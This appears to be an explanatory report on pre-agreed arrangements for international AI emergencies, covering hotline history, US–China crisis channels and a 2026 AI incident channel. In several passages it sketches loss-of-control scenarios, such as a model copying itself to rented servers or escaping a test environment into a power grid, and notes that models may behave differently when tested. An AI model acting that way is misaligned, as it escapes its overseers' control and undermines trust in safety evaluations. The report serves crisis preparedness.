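# Pre-agreed arrangements for international AI emergencies

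## Where the time goes in an international emergency

Pre-agreed arrangements for international AI emergencies are contacts, duties, conditions and limits that governments and companies settle in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them while harm is spreading. Other fields have had similar arrangements for decades. Nuclear powers keep crisis hotlines, for example, and treaties oblige states to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The newer AI versions include hotlines, which are standing, staffed lines between governments for urgent messages, and notification duties, which are obligations to tell a named authority or another state about an incident within a fixed time. They also include if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition (the trigger) is met, and red lines, which are AI uses or behaviours that the parties declare must never occur.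 In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a hotline limited to AI incidents.

The main promise of these arrangements is speed. In a crisis, diplomats would be trying to find out what had happened, whom to call and what the other side meant to do, rather than drafting a treaty. Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador, told a session at the India AI Impact Summit that diplomats think in years while AI crises unfold in milliseconds, which is a little unfair to diplomats. But crisis work takes time too, and how much of it an arrangement can save depends on which part of the work it covers.

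### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. Official definitions vary considerably. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a nonprofit's account of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in London, compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged harms and near misses. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers only events that have led to harms such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

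Most AI incidents are not emergencies. Writers on preparedness first defined emergencies in terms of national security. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to "time-sensitive national security threats" from AI. One of its three scenarios was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. Jon Truby, who works on international law at the National University of Singapore, proposed a definition for all countries in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME around the end of 2025. He would reserve the term for an extraordinary event that AI causes, that risks severe harm across borders and that exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. The definition must also cover cases where people only suspect that AI is involved, or where AI is one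 of several plausible causes. An AI emergency is therefore a confirmed or suspected AI incident that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds what one country can handle.

The clause about suspicion matters most for speed. Truby expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and AI's role to become clear later or never. If officials had to prove AI involvement before they could use an emergency arrangement, everything else would have to wait for the forensic work.

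Escalating on suspicion alone would let through many more incidents in which AI's role is unconfirmed, and officials who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, the first of which is whether AI was a causal factor. The paper applies them to ten incidents, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The framework excluded that case because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. A sensible compromise is to let suspicion justify a phone call, which takes little effort, and to ask for better evidence before anyone shuts down a service that millions of people use.

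### Why a second country needs to know

Participants in the London meeting pointed out that an incident in one country can come from a model that a company developed in a second country and runs on machines in a third. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test case, in which an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) copies itself to rented cloud servers. A government preparing for this would need to know who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to get access to the cloud company and order a shutdown. If the servers are abroad, those powers belong to another government, and the first government can only ask it to act.

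Theft raises a similar problem. A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model anywhere. The developer may see the copying but is unlikely to see the harm, which happens on other people's systems. The countries where the harm happens may see the damage without knowing that a theft preceded it. Because no one sees the whole sequence and there is little time to intervene, Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that stolen weights should trigger escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.

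The third reason is that governments may misread an incident. If an agent escaped from a company's test environment and broke into a foreign power grid, the break-in would look to that country much like a hostile state's operation. State operations using AI already exist. One of the ten incidents Gomez and colleagues examined was an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. Their framework leaves intent out of the decision to escalate, partly because responders can rarely establish it in the first assessment, but foreign governments will form a view on it anyway. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted to an online forum in August 2026, warns that by the third day those governments may be drawing conclusions from incomplete signals. It recommends opening a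 pre-agreed technical channel before anyone publicly attributes the incident to somebody abroad.

### Six steps from the first sign to the first action

Response time is the time from the start of an emergency to the first action that limits the harm. It divides into six steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Recognise it as serious.
3. Tell one's own government.
4. Tell other governments.
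5. Agree on the facts and choose a response.
6. Act.

Published schemes divide the process differently. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses detection, escalation and containment. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes four phases that Chinese authorities are extending to AI, which are prevent, warn, respond and recover. Prevention comes before the period timed here, and most of recovery comes after it. This section splits escalation into several steps because a national law can make a company call its own government, but only states can arrange for governments to call each other.

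The Future Society reports that AI incidents still surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, which are slow. Somani and colleagues find that detecting loss of control relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks, and that models may behave differently when tested. Even perfect monitoring by developers would miss some events, such as a cluster of Russian influence operations described by Gomez and colleagues. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered these operations, which left no trace in any developer's systems.

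Recognising that an event is serious can take longer than noticing it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, so whoever is on duty has to argue the case from the beginning. Gomez and colleagues propose a checklist of eight criteria meant to replace this argument. Three conditions trigger immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of control by the developer. For other incidents, the checklist covers severity, spread across borders and whether the damage is permanent. Of the ten test cases, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests an internationally recognised system of risk categories and points to the scale that the International Atomic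 Energy Agency uses to rate nuclear events.

Someone then has to report the emergency. The developer usually holds the evidence, but Gomez and colleagues note that developers also have the least incentive to report it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a company at most 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate containment. Calling another country requires a known contact there who is awake and has authority to take the message. Truby wants every country to name a contact point that answers day and night, and wants officials to be able to reach the public by authenticated analogue means, such as radio, in case the emergency has taken down the usual networks.

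Agreeing on the facts is probably the hardest step to speed up. Under the forum proposal, responders would use the first six hours to preserve logs and record model versions before anyone settles on an explanation. Independent evaluators would then test the company's account, because the company has the fastest access to the evidence and strong reasons to reach a convenient conclusion. Experts would report what happened and how sure they are, and accountable officials would decide how to respond. When an emergency crosses a border, all this happens at least twice, with each side holding part of the evidence and reluctant to reveal how it got it.

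As for acting, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) of the Transformative Futures Institute observes that very little research covers what to do once a system is already operating outside human control. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how ready governments are by listing 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rating 13 of them against a library of scenarios. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. Loss-of-control scenarios were the worst, with up to 12 of the 13 capabilities both necessary and without a substitute, so a gap in any one of them would make the whole response fail. The research team did the ratings itself, with at most two raters for each capability, and treats the numbers as tentative. The overall finding is consistent with what the London participants said about response plans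 that nobody has rehearsed.

### Adding up the steps

When each step starts only after the previous one ends, response time is a plain sum:

T = t(detect) + t(recognise) + t(tell own government) + t(tell others) + t(agree and choose) + t(act)

Some steps can overlap. If a company's government and a foreign government hear the news at the same moment, the two notifications together cost only as much as the slower one:

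T = t(detect) + t(recognise) + max[t(tell own government), t(tell others)] + t(agree and choose) + t(act)

Suppose reaching one's own government takes two hours and reaching the other government takes five. Making the calls one after the other takes seven hours, and making them in parallel takes five. If they are made in parallel, a faster line to one's own government saves no time, because the response still has to wait for the foreign call. An arrangement shortens the response only if it speeds up a step that is holding up the rest.

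Sometimes responders can skip most of the six steps. In the espionage case, Anthropic both detected and disrupted the campaign, so the first action to limit it did not have to wait for governments to agree. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices swing past a preset limit, and The Future Society recommends similar circuit breakers for AI systems. A circuit breaker reduces response time to the time needed to detect the problem and act. All six steps apply when the people who can see the problem and the people who can stop it are in different countries.

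Real emergencies are messier than the sum. Facts change, and a government that has chosen a response may have to go back and choose again. But the sum is good enough to show which part of the delay a given arrangement could remove. (How many hours each might save is a separate matter, which needs evidence from past emergencies.)

### What pre-agreement moves, and what stays

| Arrangement | Step it shortens | How |
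|---|---|---|
| Severity scale or list of triggers | Recognise as serious | Officials check a list instead of debating |
| Company's notification duty | Tell one's own government | The law fixes the recipient and the deadline |
| State's notification duty | Tell other governments | The government need not decide whether to warn |
| Hotline or incident channel | Tell other governments; part of agreeing on the facts | The contact, the line and the staff already exist |
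| If-then commitment | Recognise as serious; choose a response | The trigger and the action are already on paper |
| Red line | Recognise as serious | Nobody has to argue that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Human control of nuclear launch | None | It keeps a person in the decision |

These tools are not interchangeable. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, complains that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response get lumped together, and that the resulting mechanisms suit none of the three purposes. The Future Society makes the same point about the reporting laws in California, New York and the EU: "reporting is not response". Of the six steps, such a law speeds up only the call that reports the incident. The nuclear launch statement that the United States and China made in 2024 is in the table for a different reason, which is that it aims to stop one decision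 from becoming too fast.

The other rows all involve moving work to an earlier date. Somebody still has to find the right foreign official, define "serious" and list the possible responses, but they do it in an ordinary working week. The London policy institute Chatham House makes this case for "off-the-shelf" options, including protocols that an international organisation can activate without waiting for states to reach consensus. Governments can also agree beforehand on how to respond to a stolen model, but they will still have to establish during the emergency that a particular model was stolen.

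None of the arrangements in the table shortens the time to detection. A hotline, for example, helps only after somebody has noticed the emergency. If-then commitments come closest to being an exception, because a company that promises to act when a model shows a dangerous capability has to test for that capability. But the testing detects the capability, and a company could test without making the promise. The arrangements can therefore shorten only the part of the response that comes after detection. If an escaped model runs unnoticed for three weeks, even the best hotline cannot shorten those three weeks. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail outright if a system has gained control over significant resources before anyone detects it.

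An arrangement can also be designed for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. This is a stronger argument against detailed scripts for a single scenario than against general-purpose tools like contact lists. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule a government might use to set priorities. The exception was the strictest rule, which counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain models already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Fast coordination therefore helps in nearly every emergency,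 but on these rough figures it rarely ends one by itself.

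## How crisis hotlines work and how they have performed

A crisis hotline mainly lets a government notify others faster. The best-documented example is the text line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 and is still in use. The United States and China have had hotlines since 1998, but Beijing has often left them unanswered. The people designing an AI channel between the United States and China have borrowed from the Moscow line and tried to avoid the problem of unanswered calls.

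### What the Moscow line replaced

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter proposing a settlement. According to the State Department's header on the letter, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought it to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy translated it and dated its telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time. The White House did not have the text until 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after the letter reached the embassy. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, a second, more aggressive letter arrived the next morning, when Washington had barely prepared its answer. Kennedy ignored it and replied to the first.

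Other official messages during the crisis typically took six hours, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by Western Union, whose messenger came to collect them. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador's recollection that the embassy could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

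### How the line works

The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union carried written messages and was never a red telephone. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 that provided for teletype terminals at each end and a permanent telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each government also promised to keep its own end running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Without that promise, an official afraid to wake the premier could have delayed an urgent message.

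*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that officials chose text over a telephone for the hotline because a leader might lose his temper or say something awkward, and an interpreter might make a mistake. Each side writes in its own language, and the receiving side translates.

The two countries encrypted their messages with cipher machines from Norway, which they considered neutral. The machines scrambled and unscrambled each message using matching tapes of random characters, called one-time tapes because operators never reused them. Each side made its own tapes and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which took them to the terminal there. The tapes also largely solved the problem of authentication, because a stranger without the matching tape could not send a message that would decode into readable text.

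Each of the first American crews had an officer who translated, an enlisted translator and a teletype operator. Glenn Nordin, one of the officers, described the work in Vergun's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (2013). Both sides tested the line every hour, and Nordin sent the Soviets passages from an American geography schoolbook because he needed inoffensive text. Because of the constant testing, the crews learned of faults at once, as when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable. Satellites, fax machines and, in 2008, secure email have since replaced the original equipment, and the operators coordinate in a chat window. The hourly tests and round-the-clock staffing continue, according to The Independent's *Hello?* (2022).

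### Twenty messages in six days

Scholars can read only one set of hotline messages in full, from the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages between President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. The first reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June. The White House had no terminal yet, so the defence secretary had the Pentagon patch the line through. The archival note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) shows that Johnson's reply left at 8:57 and arrived two minutes later.

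The exchange that people usually hold up as a success came three days later, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. US planes set off towards the ship, and Moscow might have thought they were joining the war. The documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* allow a close timeline (all times are Washington's):

- 8:52 a.m.: The *Liberty* reports that it is under attack.
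- 10:15: A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy in Washington to say that the planes are only going to investigate.
- 10:40: The fleet commander orders the planes back.
- 11:00: Johnson approves a hotline message to Kosygin.
- 11:17: The Pentagon sends it.
- 11:24: The Moscow terminal receives it.
- 12:20 p.m.: Kosygin replies that he has passed the message to Egypt's President Nasser.
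- 12:30: Johnson has a quick translation of the reply.

Sending a message over the hotline took seven minutes in one direction and three in the other, but finding out what had happened and agreeing on what to say took over two hours. The telephone call to the embassy got through an hour before the hotline message, although it reached a diplomat rather than the premier. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow was still pleased with the hotline, and wrote that it existed "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents during an intense crisis."

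Simon and Simon agree that the *Liberty* messages were close to what the line's designers had in mind, but they are less impressed by the other exchanges. On 6 June Soviet leaders settled their position at about 3 a.m. but did not send it to Johnson until 1:34 p.m., a delay that the hotline's speed could not prevent. On 10 June Kosygin threatened action, "including military", and the two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. A KGB officer had instructions to find out informally how Washington would react if the Soviets intervened, but he did not meet his American contact until lunch, after the exchange was over. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor place to negotiate, partly because it is faster than the channels that might supply better information.

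### Washington and Beijing

In April 1998, the United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. Their defence ministries agreed on a second line, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008, after years of talks that Patterson describes in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives the longest account of how these lines have performed. The table below is based on it, except for the 2009 entry, which comes from a news story carried by Setopati.

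| Year | Crisis | What happened when Washington tried to make contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | "It just rang"; officials talked about 24 hours later |
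| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The crew ignored radio requests, and apparently nobody used the defence link |
| 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | The US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
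| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refused the defence secretary's call |

Accounts differ on whether the US used its presidential hotline with China in 2001. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says a call on it went unanswered. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* says the hotline was not used and that China did not respond on other lines for 24 hours. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, remembered a silence of more than 12 hours. She said she ended it by having Argentine officials take a phone to her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue, according to Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*. Either delay would be too long in a fast-moving AI emergency.

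The Defense Telephone Link is slow even under its own rules. Under a 2015 annex on its use, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the caller should submit a written proposal with the names and titles of both speakers, the reason for the call and two possible times. The caller should normally give 48 hours' notice, and the other side has 24 hours to accept or decline in writing. Elmgren and Koh describe the 48 hours as a requirement, which slightly overstates the rule. During a crisis, either side may request a call without notice and offer a lower-ranking officer to speed things up, but the annex is voluntary and states only a hope that the call will take place within 48 hours of the request. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that the 48-hour window slows every Chinese military line except those on the Indian border, where battalion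 and brigade commanders can talk immediately.

Procedure does not explain why Chinese officers did not answer in 2022 and 2023, though. Sedney, the American official who negotiated the defence link, said that they picked up when the Pentagon made test calls but not in crises. Freeman and McFarland give several reasons. Chinese leaders tend to think a hotline encourages US patrols near China's coast by making them feel safer. They also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve. And because information flows down from the top, an official who talks to a foreign government before the leadership has decided on a line, which may take days, risks being accused of foreign influence.

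The Jamestown analysis adds that Beijing's leaders probably do not fear immediate escalation when they leave a call unanswered, and do when they answer. That fits 2020, when China thought an attack might be coming and welcomed the call, and 2023, when its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for one. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, and Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit for 2020 to unofficial go-betweens who had told the Pentagon how worried Beijing was. Still, the pattern is the most useful finding here for designers of an AI channel, because it suggests that China answers when it feels threatened by the event itself.

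### Channels for ordinary days

Some lines carry messages all the time, not only in crises. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began exchanging information about the two arsenals on 1 April 1988. The State Department runs the American one. After the Soviet Union broke up, the network grew to include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres to exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from the other country and that its victims might mistake for an act of war. Of all the uses of arrangements inherited from the Cold War, this is the closest to AI.

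China and the United States also have a routine forum, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, under which naval and air officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The meetings have continued, with interruptions. China suspended them to protest Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the White House later said that they would resume, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. They have not become an emergency line. Politico, cited in The Watch, concluded that such talks gave the two militaries no reliable link in a crisis, either among senior leaders or between crews at sea.

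A routine channel gives officials something to do in quiet months, which is probably why such channels survive. Regular use also means that the people on either end know one another and that they discover a broken connection before they need it. But a forum that meets a few times a year does not provide a line that somebody answers at any hour, and an AI channel would need both.

### Three designs for an AI channel

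Ruhl argued early on that Washington and Beijing should either open a dedicated AI line or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. His legal model is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline. An AI version could include advance warning of large training runs and new military systems that use AI, much as the 1971 agreement covered planned missile launches. In one of his two scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon wants China to know that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. In the other, China learns that a powerful AI system in a third country's laboratory is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing may have only minutes to act together.

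Using existing lines would be quick to arrange. Elmgren and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that it would not be enough. The officers who answer those lines could not judge whether a technical report mattered, the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, and politics has repeatedly silenced the phones. In 2026 they proposed a separate channel on these principles:

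- It has two members, because the United States and China lead in AI and a larger group would take longer to coordinate.
- It deals only with technical information about incidents, and regular non-emergency messages keep it working.
- It is voluntary, carries communication only, and gives neither side an advantage.
- It covers risks that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by groups other than states. Attacks that one government clearly blames on the other go elsewhere.
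- Both governments recognise it formally, with provisions for renewal.
- Civilian agencies run it.
- It can take on more members or duties later.

Elmgren and Koh set a high threshold for an incident: it must be a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes most AI incidents and any slow decline in a model's performance. A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it operates. The framework draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing, reporting and response. The slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describe sharing as continuous and in several directions, and reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds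 like something a regulator demands.

The proposal would put the State Department in charge on the American side because it already runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers, would provide technical support. China's foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. The proposal also suggests that the Cyberspace Administration could lead, since it has the technical staff. These arrangements are provisional, and the division of labour may be the proposal's weakest part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and authorise a follow-up, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process."

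Godek and Elmgren's 2026 plan, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, supplies some of that process. Modelled on the maritime agreement, it would set up a standing dialogue with a coordinating group and specialised subgroups. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures, and review incidents together afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part. Existing defence channels would still handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's lost drone. US officials announced plans for an incident line just before the September 2026 summit.

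### One message through the channel

Suppose an American company discovers that criminals have copied the weights of one of its models and are running them on rented servers in several countries, including China. Elmgren and Koh's principles cover this case because it involves theft by a third party and effects that cross a border.

The company tells CAISI, which already tests its models before release. A channel between governments can't help if the company doesn't report the theft, and Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. CAISI's staff then fill in a standard form that they and the Chinese agreed on beforehand. A useful form would record when the theft was discovered, what the model can do, what the copies are doing now, how a network operator could recognise them, and whom to contact. It would not name suspects or reveal what intelligence agencies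 know, because the channel excludes attribution and intelligence. A State Department officer checks the form and sends it.

In Beijing, a duty officer confirms that the message has arrived. Someone translates it, unless the form already includes a Chinese version, and passes it to the Cyberspace Administration's engineers. Elmgren and Koh want the message to reach technical staff without first going up the political chain, which would break with normal Chinese practice. The engineers look for the servers and may reply with a question or a note that they have found three machines and shut them down. They may also send nothing, because the channel is voluntary. If both governments had adopted Godek and Elmgren's dialogue, their officials would review the case together some weeks later.

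Sending a message would take seconds. As in 1967, officials would spend most of the time deciding what to say. A form with fixed fields helps because they can fill in blanks instead of negotiating each sentence within their own government.

### If nobody answers

China might treat this line as it has treated the others. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes the unanswered call of 2023 as a possible preview of an AI hotline. Ruhl sees the same danger but takes the record as a reason to work harder on a shared habit of using hotlines.

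Elmgren and Koh rely on civilian hosts and routine traffic. Both should help somewhat, but there is evidence against each. China suspended climate talks as well as military ones after Pelosi's visit, so political disputes can disrupt civilian channels too. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge this and claim only that military institutions are more exposed. Routine test calls on the defence link were answered, but the link still failed in crises.

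The kind of message involved is a better reason for optimism. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, Washington was calling about something one side had done to the other, and Beijing had reasons to let it wait. A warning about stolen weights is about a danger to China, which makes it more like 2020. It is also useful without a reply, as long as somebody reads it, so the choice of text matters. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion that a text line should let the recipient confirm receipt without a formal reply. A junior official could then press a button without committing the government to anything, and the sender would know that the message had arrived.

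This would not be enough when the sender needs the other side to act, for example by shutting down servers that only Chinese authorities can reach. It would also not be enough if an AI emergency started during a confrontation over Taiwan, when Chinese officials might be under orders not to talk to Americans.

### False or incomplete warnings

A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it. Simon and Simon suspect that the first Soviet hotline message, on 5 June 1967, was a diversion to give the Arab armies more time. The message was vague, lacked urgency, and mentioned only Egypt and Israel, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, which suggests that the Soviets wrote it before the war. The evidence is circumstantial, since little of it comes from the Soviet side.

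Johnson appears to have sent his *Liberty* message in good faith, but it gave Kosygin inaccurate information. It said the planes' sole purpose was to investigate, although the fleet had authorised the pilots to use force to protect the ship. By the time the message left, the planes already had orders to turn back. Early AI warnings will contain similar errors, because the people writing them will also have incomplete information.

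In the same week, Kosygin's government also came to believe an American claim by checking it. Soviet media were reporting that American planes had joined the attack on Egypt. Johnson denied it over the hotline and pointed out that the Soviets knew where his carriers were. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the denial, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. So a warning about AI should, where possible, include something the recipient can check. A list of server addresses would do, since Chinese engineers could inspect the machines themselves. A claim about what the model can do is harder to test without a copy of it, and a claim that the thieves have no link to any government may be impossible to test.

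The designers' content rules help with some of this. Keeping attribution out removes the claims that a rival is least likely to accept. Godek and Elmgren's joint reviews would let each side compare old messages with what came out later, so a government that had sent false warnings would find it harder to get the next one believed. The rules cannot help governments decide in the first hours whether an incident belongs in the channel. Elmgren and Koh exclude attacks that one side clearly attributes to the other, but often nobody yet knows whether an intrusion comes from a state, a criminal or a runaway agent. A sensible rule would be to send the facts while the source is unknown and to move the argument elsewhere once someone makes an accusation.

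### Trading the channel for concessions

The last objection is that China might demand something in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh say it has done so with earlier mechanisms. It has at least tied hotlines to other disputes. When the US defence secretary sought contact in 2021, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman replied that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

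Elmgren and Koh answer that neither government will withhold the channel as leverage if both feel they need it, and they see signs that both do. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, Washington moved towards closer oversight of the most capable systems. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and President Xi has spoken about technology slipping out of control. Elmgren also visited China shortly before the May 2026 summit with two other American researchers to discuss loss of control, and the three then argued for cooperation in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). These are reasonable signs, though governments can worry about the same danger and still disagree about who should bear the burden of reducing it.

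The channel also leaves little to bargain over, because it is cheap and voluntary, and if China holds back it loses the warnings as well. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends the same approach for the wider AI dialogue, which it says should be a regular exchange between specialists, with no trading of concessions.

Kimmel asked seven former US officials with negotiating experience and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate the chances of progress on twelve possible topics for talks on AI. The former officials gave better than even odds only to nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is limited evidence because it covered only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts. But Freeman and McFarland's history suggests that agreeing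 to a channel is easier than getting it used. China has often agreed to new crisis mechanisms soon after a confrontation to repair relations, then not used them in the next one.

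## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It resembles the channel Elmgren and Koh had argued for. Each government's account of the agreement has only one sentence about the channel, and by early December there was no public sign that anybody could send a warning through it.

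### How the two governments got there

The two countries had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without another round while incidents involving frontier models multiplied. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

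Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model probably helped end the gap, though the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic restricted the model's release in spring 2026 because it feared hackers would use it. Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* covered the decision together with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a "protocol" with China to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminal groups. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-respected foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay on 13 May that cited Mythos as an example of a risk that had become global.

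President Trump arrived in Beijing the same day. After his visit, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's account of the summit, quotes Bessent naming the talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen.

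On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the two sides would meet shortly before Xi's visit. Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month. They expected more American controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

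Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, along with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. According to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the main item was a trade truce that was about to expire, with AI and critical minerals also up for discussion. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said by the next morning whether it accepted.

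Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth and latest round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That is an unusual place for a safety channel, and the placement may matter later. The governments announced the agreement five days after Bessent's proposal, so they probably had not had time to work out how to run the channel.

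Trump did not seem to want any new arrangement. Early on 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China felt the same and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reprints the post. That day Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump's account of China's position was wrong, or at least not the one Xi wished to present. The two governments still agreed to the channel. It only carries messages and doesn't limit what any company may build, so a president who opposes guardrails could accept it.

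### One agreement, two texts

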